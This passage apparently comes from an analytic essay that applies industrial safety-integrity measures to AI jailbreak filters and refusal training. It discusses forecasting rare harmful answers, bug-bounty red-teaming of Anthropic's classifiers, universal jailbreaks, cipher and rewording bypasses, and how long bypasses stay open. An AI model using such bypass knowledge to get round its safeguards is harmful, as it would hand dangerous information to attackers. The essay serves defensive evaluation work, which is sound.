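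1. Measure p for each tested prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of tested prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.
5. Convert back to a probability: p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. The highest values from many distributions tend toward one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. The finding that elicitation probabilities follow the Gumbel pattern is empirical.

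For the experiment, a version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about chemical and biological weapons and other dangerous substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, p was the probability that a prompt would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information.

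The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. With 1,000 tested prompts, the average miss was a factor of 16 to 29, depending on how many prompts the forecast covered. Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, a few large misses raise these averages. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

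A SIL band spans a factor of ten, so this accuracy is poor by the standards of a valve calculation. Such an estimate is still useful to a developer whose tests have found no failures. Jones and colleagues' estimates were much closer, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, when they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword. That test was easier, because 100 to 500 answers per prompt can only detect fairly large probabilities.

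These experiments measured the models' own refusals. A developer could try the same fit on a filter's scores, since a harmful prompt that the filter barely blocked is similarly informative.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a team tests 1,000 harmful prompts. The most dangerous has a 0.0001 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the tenth most dangerous has a 0.000001 chance. (These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the line goes through these two points instead of all ten.) An ordinary test with one answer per prompt would have less than a 0.2% chance of showing any failures.

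In powers of ten, the probabilities 0.000001 and 0.0001 are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. A straight line in ψ means each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6, or two thirds.

| Worst prompt in | Exponent | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.002 |
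| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 0.065 |

Somebody who found the worst of 100,000 prompts and sent it 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting a harmful answer.

The PFD per request is the average over all prompts, and it looks far better. Continuing the line through the whole tail gives about 0.0000013, so the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 harmful requests a year would give one or two harmful answers a year on average. Supporting a PFD that low with tests would take about 2.3 million of them without a failure. However, more than 90% of the average comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so it depends almost entirely on the extrapolation.

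The forecast also depends on which prompts happen to be tested. If the most dangerous tested prompt had a probability of 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would drop from 0.017 to 0.0027.

### What breaks the forecast

Like failure-free testing, the method assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, but they did not test what happens when the distribution changes. It could change if people find new uses for a model or if attackers change their prompts after each refusal.

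Rewording a harmful request can greatly change the chance that a model answers it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 0.00000013 for the original and 0.28 for the worst rewording. Tests written in one style may therefore reveal little about how a model handles the same requests in another.

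The forecast can also fail when the distribution stays the same. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 uses a cipher and that such prompts get a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores will almost always come from ordinary prompts. The fitted line would still give 0.017 for the worst of 100,000 prompts, when the true figure would probably be 0.5, and the team could not detect the error from the fit. The cipher alone would add 0.00001 to the PFD, about eight times the forecast average.

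Angell and colleagues also tried a worst-case forecast, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolating a curve. The tester deliberately generates failures more often than they would normally occur, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability under the altered procedure, then:

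probability of failure = average, over inputs drawn from q, of [p(x) / q(x) if x causes a failure, otherwise 0]

As an invented example, suppose the altered procedure makes every failing input 100,000 times more common. If 20 of 1,000 sampled inputs fail, each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, and the estimated failure probability is 20 / 1,000 / 100,000 = 0.0000002. Ordinary sampling would need about five million inputs to produce one failure.

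In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating rare failures on small models with one, two and four layers. The "failure" was a chosen token becoming the model's top prediction on random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. The researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish its true probability, which was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. For a one-in-a-billion failure, ordinary sampling would need about 15,000 times as many runs to expect a single occurrence.

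Their two importance samplers used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each input token would affect the output, to sample more of the inputs likely to trigger the target. Both beat ordinary sampling. The simpler one, which changed each token's probability separately, did better on the smaller models, while the one that accounted for interactions between tokens did better on the larger ones.

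Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They kept the prompt fixed and made the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activity. They then weighted each harmful answer by how probable it was under the original model. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001.

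Smaller estimates are harder to trust. The reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the comparison left out prompts for which those samples contained no harmful answer. One estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is far too small to check with that many samples. The method also needs the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside assessor may not. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason before answering, so they did not test long conversations in which an attacker might gradually get a model to stop refusing.

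### Modelling the network's internal activity

Importance sampling only works if the search finds some failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code. No search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. They hoped to do something similar for language models by modelling the model's activity just before the output.

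The best version of the method splits each recorded activity pattern into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded patterns into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial patterns that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true.

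In Wu and Hilton's tests, this method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates: an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to known true probabilities.

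Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those true probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. For a safety claim, an overestimate is the better error because it will lead an assessor to ask for more protection than necessary, whereas an assessor could mistake an estimate of zero for proof of safety.

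Another proposed method, multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If each of nine stages has a one in ten chance given the stage before, the event has a probability of 0.1^9, or one in a billion, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities near 0.1. In the version tested, each stage moves the model's internal activity closer to producing the target. This method was less biased than recombination, but scored worse when the loss penalized underestimates heavily. For the different methods, errors varied across targets by a factor of between 4 and more than 1,000. Even the reference figures were uncertain, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

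Parulekar and Liu used the same small models, and they call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples complete texts, but its experiments measured the readability of stories from a small model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses no samples, but it deals with simple networks that have random, untrained weights. No one has yet shown that any of these methods can estimate a failure probability of one in a billion for a production chatbot.

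### Certificates for refusals and filters

A statistical certificate makes the more modest, more defensible claim that the failure rate is at most a stated α at a stated confidence. *Lumos* (2025) does this for language models by specifying a distribution of prompts, drawing independent samples from it and calculating a confidence interval from the number of acceptable answers.

The calculation is the same as for failure-free testing, so the same sample sizes apply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight test suites and found that even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, could show only that the failure rate was no higher than about 0.14%, at 95% confidence, if no failures occurred. The sampling rule matters as much as the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that developers count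 in different ways, for instance by giving a model up to 30 attempts at each task, and that such counts cannot simply be treated as numbers of independent tests.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) presents a method for turning a general language model into a filter. The method repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions to find the version that blocks the fewest harmless requests while keeping the missed-attack rate below α. Choosing the best of many versions on the same test data would normally invalidate the certificate, much as repeated retesting does, so the method limits the information the search gets from the held-out data.

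All these guarantees hold only for prompts like those in the calibration data. *CRC-Screen* (2026) tested how much a mismatch matters for a filter that looks for dangerous sequences in DNA orders. It left one family of organisms at a time out of the calibration data and then tested the filter on that family. The distance between the calibration and test distributions was 0.19 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This mismatch loosened the guarantee far more than the limited sample size did, so collecting more of the same data would barely have helped. An increase of around 0.19 in the guaranteed miss rate would make the guarantee too weak to support even SIL 1, although the filter's actual miss rate may be much lower.

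*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applied certificates from one dataset to another, on tasks such as producing structured data. With fixed certificates, the error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that kept learning from correct labels, and withheld any answer it could not certify, stayed within the limit in all 16, but it needed feedback on withheld answers as well as released ones. The paper shows that if the inputs may change arbitrarily, no method that ever releases an answer can guarantee the limit using feedback on released answers alone.

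A chat service usually gets less feedback than that, because nobody checks most of the answers it releases. The monitor also withheld between 3% and 35% of answers on the streams where it could operate. On the hypothetical service with ten million harmless requests a day, even 3% would mean 300,000 false refusals.

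## Does a failure probability still mean anything against an attacker?

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over demands that arise independently of the safeguard's weaknesses. High gas pressure is no more likely in the week when a valve has seized, but an attacker searches for an input that the filter misses and then keeps using it. Random tests, forecasts and certificates all rely on future demands resembling the tested ones, but attackers deliberately make different ones.

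### One filter, two failure probabilities

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter misses one in a million harmful requests from people who have no jailbreak. Somebody then finds a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time. The PFD is now 0.95 for that person and still 0.000001 for everyone else. As the jailbreak spreads, the average PFD over all harmful requests rises through every SIL band.

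| Share of harmful requests that use the jailbreak | Average PFD | Matching low-demand band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | beyond SIL 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.00095 | SIL 3 |
| 1% | 0.0095 | SIL 2 |
| 10% | 0.095 | SIL 1 |
| 20% | 0.19 | none |

The filter is the same in every row. A tester who sampled real demands before anyone had the jailbreak would have correctly reported the first row's figure, which could have been out of date a week later.

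The average PFD is still useful for harms such as abusive messages, where the harm depends on the total number that get through. For a biological weapon, the concern is the few people capable of using the help, who may also be the most likely to find or obtain a jailbreak. The safeguard's PFD against them could be close to 0.95 even if the published average was in the SIL 3 band.

### Is robustness mathematically impossible?

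If every filter has some input that defeats it, a determined attacker's chance of success might always approach 1. The trade publication CybersecAsia reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "argues robustness is mathematically impossible". NIST's own announcement, from 9 June 2026, describes a narrower result, a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

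The proof is in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. It adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The argument has four steps:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt makes a longer one that it should also block.
2. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. Some blocked prompts are therefore beyond the reach of any program that short.
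3. Suppose that a checker could verify this fact about a particular prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and print it.
4. For large n, the search program is itself shorter than n, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify the fact.

The checker cannot verify a statement about how short a program can produce a prompt, but that statement isn't about whether the prompt is harmful. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones that the policy blocks. Vassilev concludes that every policy will let some adversarial prompts through, but this doesn't follow from the theorem without a further argument. A filter that blocks every message is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it even though no prompt gets past it.

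A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a list could in principle classify every one correctly. But Vassilev notes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all.

Every useful filter may still have some prompt that breaks it, and the steady supply of new jailbreaks is better evidence for this than the theorem is. But the existence of such a prompt doesn't determine a failure probability. At most, the theorem rules out a filter with a PFD of zero across all possible inputs. Vassilev doesn't give a failure rate or estimate the effort needed to find a working prompt, and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one.

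*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, how to construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones. No efficient filter can therefore protect every possible model. The paper does not show that any chatbot now in service is such a model. Its result concerns filters outside the model, so it may not apply to probes that read the model's internal activity.

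NIST recommends continually searching for new jailbreaks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly. The stated goal is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. Regardless of the theorem, a developer could in principle measure progress toward that goal.

### What IEC 61508 requires

Industrial plants face attackers too, but IEC 61508 leaves most of that problem to other standards. The draft third edition that the British Standards Institution released for comment requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, at all relevant stages of the system's life. If a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, the draft calls protective measures essential but does not specify them. It also excludes the precautions that keep unauthorised people from damaging a safety system, and refers readers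 instead to IEC 62443, a series on industrial control system security, and IEC TR 63069, a report on coordinating safety with security. In the later wording on Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, the IEC 61508 series sets no requirements for malevolent action beyond the hazard and risk analysis.

An engineer can list "somebody disables the overpressure trip" as a hazard, but the PFD formula has no term for it. The calculated figure applies only if nobody interferes. Multiplying the failure probabilities of several protective measures has the same limitation, since one intruder may be able to disable several of them.

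### The TRITON attack

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of a refinery outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. It alleges that he and others installed malware, now known as TRITON, on Schneider Electric safety equipment. The indictment alleges that they designed the malware to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, but that it caused a fault instead and the safety system shut the refinery down twice.

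A notice from the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, identifies the targets as Triconex Tricon controllers. TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate No. 968/EZ 105.06/06* (2006) approves Tricon version 10.2.1 for applications up to SIL 3. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government security advisory, lists firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4 as vulnerable, which includes the certified version's number. Neither the certificate nor the advisory identifies the version at the refinery.

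The certificate may still have been right. The inspectors tested the controller against standards for functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic interference, furnaces and fire alarms, none of which is a security standard. Every failure they assumed or inserted in the new modules led to an alarm or a safe shutdown. The PFD calculation assumed a yearly proof test, eight-hour repairs and a 1% share of failures with a common cause, which could defeat the controller's triplicated design. That share may be realistic for parts that break by chance, but it does not limit an attacker who changes the software and can try to disable all three channels together.

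The attack would not necessarily appear in the product's reliability record either. Schneider Electric's *Tricon*, a product page, credits the platform with more than one billion hours "with no failure on demand". The two shutdowns do not contradict this, because a shutdown without a hazardous condition is a spurious trip. A billion hours would be impressive evidence about wear and ordinary design faults, but very weak evidence about the next intruder, just as a filter's clean record from before anyone attacked it is weak evidence about the next jailbreak.

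### Grading security by the attacker

IEC 62443 has its own four levels, each describing the kind of attacker a system should withstand. The table condenses the summary in Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*.

| Security level | Typical threat | Skills | Means | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violation | None | Unintentional | One person |
| SL 2 | Cybercriminal or hacker | General | Simple | One person with low resources |
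| SL 3 | Hacktivist or terrorist | Specific to industrial control | Sophisticated attack | A group with moderate resources |
| SL 4 | Nation state | Specific to industrial control | Sophisticated campaign | Large teams from several disciplines |

A product can have a high safety level and a low security level. The maker's May 2018 announcement, *Schneider Electric releases Tricon CX version 11.3* (2018), describes a newer controller as certified up to SIL 3 and compliant with IEC 62443. A later version, Tricon CX 12, is certified to SL 1, the lowest security level, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate No. 968/CSA 1000.01/23* (2023). Protection against an attack by a state institute would call for SL 4. The certificate covers only the controller, though, and a plant owner can put other protections around it. IEC explains that owners divide the plant into zones and give each zone a target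 level based on threat and risk.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, use a similar idea called attack potential. Evaluators score an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. They then judge whether the product resists attackers with up to a stated level of attack potential, which ranges from basic to high.

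Neither scheme gives a probability. An owner who knows that a zone meets SL 3 still cannot calculate how often a hacker group would get through, so the level cannot replace the PFD in an accident calculation. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* objects that attacker-based levels make a security risk hard to compare with the other risks that a company could pay to prevent. It adds that many companies grade by the consequences of a breach instead.

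Universal jailbreaks are a further problem, because grading a filter by the skill needed to defeat it is informative only while each attacker needs that skill. Once a jailbreak is public, anyone can copy it to defeat a filter that only experts could defeat before.

### Effort in place of time

A failure probability can still describe resistance to attack if it depends on how hard the attacker tries. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993) as an alternative to the security levels of their day. They argued that those levels reflected the safeguards developers had built in and couldn't be used to infer how a system would behave under attack, which is much the same objection Redmill makes to SILs.

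Reliability engineers usually measure failures against time. But a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, so time is a poor measure of the strain on its security. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with effort, which combines an attacker's money, hours, skill and experience, including any practice on other systems. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e is:

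R(e) = P(E > e)

In the simplest case, each extra hour of effort has the same chance of success. Suppose a skilled attacker needs an average of 200 hours (an invented figure) to find a jailbreak. Then the chance that the safeguard survives e hours of effort is R(e) = exp(−e/200), and the chance of a breach is 1 − R(e).

| Hours of skilled effort | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 21 | 10% |
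| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

This filter stays within the SIL 1 limit of 0.1 only against people who give up before 21 hours. For a determined attacker with 100 hours to have only a 0.01 chance of success, the average effort needed to break the filter would have to be about 10,000 hours. A developer who quotes a single probability against attackers therefore has to state how much attacker effort it assumes.

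The constant rate is convenient but doubtful. Attackers usually try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the chance of success per hour as they continue, while learning from failed attempts raises it. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might cancel out, and left the question to experiments. They also considered whether some systems might never fail however much effort an attacker makes, in which case R(e) would level off above zero. That is the opposite of Vassilev's conclusion, and it seems much too hopeful for a public filter that reads free text.

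Adding up effort across attackers is harder still. If the breach rate is constant and attackers are independent, 1,000 people who spend an hour each have the same 99.3% chance of at least one breach as one person who spends 1,000 hours. In practice, a thousand beginners might all try the same few ideas, or they might try enough different ones to find something that one expert would miss. A public chatbot faces both crowds and persistent individuals, so a small red team's hours do not convert directly into hours of attack by the public.

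Littlewood and colleagues accepted the main objection to a PFD, that security never has a fixed operational profile because attackers learn and invent new inputs. They doubted that this made probability useless, because a system's owner is uncertain about unexpected inputs whether an attacker or nature produced them. On this view, the probability expresses somebody's uncertainty, so it can differ between people. The attacker knows what she will try but not how the system will respond, while the owner may know the system better but cannot predict her choices and may never notice some of her successes.

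This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it doesn't supply the numbers. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, ran two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward. According to slides from LAAS, a French laboratory, researchers who planned to collect data on real attacks did not expect to get plausible attack rates or effort distributions. AI developers have an advantage, because red teams can legally attack a filter and log their hours until they find a jailbreak. Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems that have modest security requirements, since only those are breached often enough to study.

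### How long a bypass stays open

Effort measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak, but not what happens after somebody finds one. Littlewood and colleagues restricted their measure to the first breach through each vulnerability because some vulnerabilities allow many more breaches with little extra effort. They left the parallel with availability, the share of time a system works, for later research.

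That parallel suits universal jailbreaks well. Suppose that four working bypasses appear each year and that each stays live for 14 days before the developer blocks it. (Both numbers are invented.) For anyone who obtains every bypass at once:

share of time open = 4 × 14 / 365 = 0.153, or about 15%

This is the same kind of quantity as a valve's PFDavg, and at 0.153 it is too high for SIL 1. The next table shows how long the safeguard could stand open each year at each limit.

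| Limit on the share of time open | Total time open per year | Time per bypass, with four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.5 days | 9.1 days |
| 0.01 | 3.65 days | 22 hours |
| 0.001 | 8.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 0.0001 | 53 minutes | 13 minutes |

A fully automatic system might block a known bypass within two hours, but a process that needs people to notice a jailbreak, retrain the filter and check for new false refusals would struggle to meet that time.

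The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- a live bypass works on every request, and the filter misses nothing else
- bypasses do not overlap, and each fix is permanent and creates no new weakness
- the person obtains each bypass as soon as it exists
- that person needs the harmful answer at a random moment and cannot wait.

A bypass's duration also has to be counted from when somebody first finds it, which may be long before the developer hears of it. If three of the four bypasses last 14 days and one stays private for 200 days, the safeguard is open for 242 days a year, or 66% of the time. The developer's own red team can reduce this time by finding private bypasses itself, much as a proof test finds a seized valve.

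If only 1% of the people who make harmful requests obtain the bypasses, and they make requests as often as everyone else, the average PFD falls to about 0.0015, in the SIL 2 band. The PFD for the people who have the bypasses is still 15%.

The assumption about waiting matters most, because attackers can choose when to attack. If bypasses appear at random times, an attacker who waits up to w days succeeds if a bypass is live at the start or appears during the wait. With four bypasses a year, each live for d days, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−4(w + d)/365). This formula accounts for overlapping bypasses, so the chance without waiting is 14% instead of 15%.

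| Longest wait | Chance of success, bypasses live for 14 days | Chance of success, bypasses live for 22 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 1% |
| 30 days | 38% | 29% |
| 90 days | 68% | 63% |
| One year | 98% | 98% |

Faster fixes help greatly against people who try once and leave, but hardly at all against someone who can wait a year. To keep that person's chance of finding a bypass during the year below 10%, new bypasses would have to appear only about once every ten years. Quick fixes do limit how much an attacker can extract from each bypass. 22 hours may be too short for an attacker who needs weeks of detailed help, but it is long enough to get a single answer.

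## What do published tests of jailbreak filters and refusals show?

Since January 2025, developers, government testers and research groups have published results from several large attempts to break AI safeguards. Most report measures such as jailbreaks found or hours spent searching, rather than failures per demand. The formulas for failure-free testing and attacker effort can turn some of these counts into bounds, but the bounds are much weaker than one would expect from the headline figures.

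### Anthropic's first bug bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test, which is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic put two filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one to check the user's input and the other to check the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack them, and about 183 took an active part. Participants were offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The total effort, estimated from usage logs, was about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

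None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that standard. When the graders required full detail, no report contained more than five. Sharma and colleagues think the highest-scoring reports relied more on weaknesses in the grading than on weaknesses in the filters, so the partial successes may have been less useful than their scores imply.

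One report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the participant after the output filter had flagged the answer. The equivalent fault in an industrial plant is a valve that closes too slowly after the sensor has worked. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the error.

The tested version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. At that rate, the hypothetical service with ten million harmless messages a day would refuse 4.4 million of them. The 4,720 hours of testing were therefore done on a filter that refused too much for any developer to offer to the public.

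Anthropic later tested the same two-filter design at a usable threshold, set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that this time participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question at half detail, after an average of 27 hours each. The looser threshold may explain part of the difference, but the questions, the rewards and the guarded model had also changed.

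### What filters add to trained refusal

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much of the protection came from the filters. The table shows, for two test sets, the share of attacks that obtained a harmful answer.

| Safeguards | Sample of prompts from the bounty | New jailbreak attempts on chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 16% | close to 100%, by selection |
| Trained refusal | about 14% | 86% |
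| Trained refusal and an input filter | 2% | not reported |
| Trained refusal, input filter and output filter | 0.5% | under 5% |

Trained refusal has an apparent failure rate of 14% in one column and 86% in the other because the prompts differ. In the first set, bounty participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters, so even an unprotected model seldom gave the harmful information. The second set includes only attempts that worked on an unprotected model. Compared with an unprotected model, refusal training stopped about one harmful answer in eight in the first set and one in seven in the second. Its risk reduction factor against jailbreaks was therefore only about 1.15, whereas the filters reduced the remaining harmful answers by a factor of 28 in the first set and at least 17 in the second.

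Refusal training is much more effective against plain requests than against jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues tested five open models without any jailbreak, and the models gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 16.6% of requests on the first try. A developer who wants to credit refusals with reducing risk would therefore need separate figures for plain requests and jailbreaks, with almost no credit for jailbreaks.

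The filters in the second column were an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. They raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A version covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74%.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues ran the same kind of bounty on four systems and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The interval in the table is calculated from their counts with the standard formula for rare events.

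| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 90% interval | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 11 to 30 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.6 to 28 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3.5 to 18 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.3 to 24 | 0 |

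Anthropic designed the fourth system for production. Participants attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries, some of which may really have been harmful. At that rate, it would flag about 5,000 messages a day on the hypothetical service, compared with 4.4 million for the 2025 prototype.

It is less certain whether the fourth system is also harder to break than the others. At the first system's discovery rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, they would produce one or none 48% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the third and fourth systems. It gave participants free access, showed them the old questions with their scoring guides, replaced four of the eight questions, and raised the top reward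 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourth system's results the strongest of the four, which is true of the counts, but one discovery can't establish even a twofold difference.

The third system also shows that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

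### Why one discovery in 198,000 queries is not a PFD

One discovery in 198,000 search attempts is a rate of about 0.000005. If this were a probability of failure on demand (PFD), it would be better than SIL 4 requires, and even the 95% upper bound, 0.000024, would fall in the SIL 4 band. But calculating a PFD requires counting failures and demands, not discoveries and search attempts.

A jailbreak method can be reused, but it would appear in the bounty's statistics as one vulnerability no matter how many people copied it or how many harmful answers they got with it.

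The number of queries is just as hard to interpret. Participants sent about 114 an hour on average, and many were exploratory steps that the participant did not expect to succeed. A team that used a program to try ten small variations of each idea might find the same single vulnerability after two million queries, and its discovery rate would be ten times lower against an identical filter. The total also depends on whose queries the researchers include. Cunningham and colleagues excluded participants who had fewer than 5% of their queries blocked, because some might have been using the free access for other purposes.

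The count also depends on the threshold for a high-risk vulnerability, which excludes an attack that answered five of the eight questions. That threshold is reasonable if a weapons project needs most of the answers, but not if one answer supplies the step the attacker was missing.

### What 1,736 hours do bound

Hours are a better basis than queries, because they measure the attacker's effort. If searchers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, then T hours without a discovery give a 95% lower bound on the average effort needed:

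average effort ≥ T / −ln(0.05) = 1,736 / 3.00 ≈ 580 hours

The bounty results are therefore compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of searching. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability, for which the same reasoning gives an upper bound of one per 366 hours. Each bound can be used to calculate the highest chance of success, consistent with the data, for an attacker who works for a given time.

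| Hours of effort | Universal jailbreak | High-risk vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 16% | 24% |
| 200 | 29% | 42% |

If the demand is one attacker's campaign, these results support a failure probability below 0.1, the limit for SIL 1, only for campaigns shorter than about 61 hours. For SIL 2, the maximum campaign length is under six hours. The next table gives the number of red-team hours without a universal jailbreak that would support each probability limit for a 100-hour campaign. A person-year here is 2,000 hours.

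| Highest chance of success in 100 hours | Clean hours needed | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,843 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 29,800 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 299,400 | 150 |

A large developer could meet the requirement in the first row, and perhaps the second if it had a year or two and did not change the filter during that time. The 2025 bounty would have met the first even at its lowest estimate of 3,242 hours, but it tested the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

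These bounds assume that every hour of searching is equally likely to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that 95% of the 1,736 hours came from people who would never have found one, and 5% from experts who need 50 hours on average. The bounty would still have an 18% chance of ending without a universal jailbreak, while a single expert with 100 hours would have an 86% chance of finding one. The footnote about the third system suggests that the best attackers are in fact better than bounty participants. The 1,736 hours are also an estimate from usage logs, and the 2025 study's interval shows that such estimates can be off by a third or more.

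Publications often quote the time a successful searcher spent, which differs from the total time all searchers spent per discovery. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in the fourth system spent 30 hours, but all the searchers together spent 1,736 hours. Comparing an individual time for one system with a total time for another would mix two different measures.

### A miss rate on stored jailbreaks

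One published figure does have the form of a failure rate. Cunningham and colleagues tested several classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain weapons information. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used as training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better, partly because the two make somewhat different mistakes.

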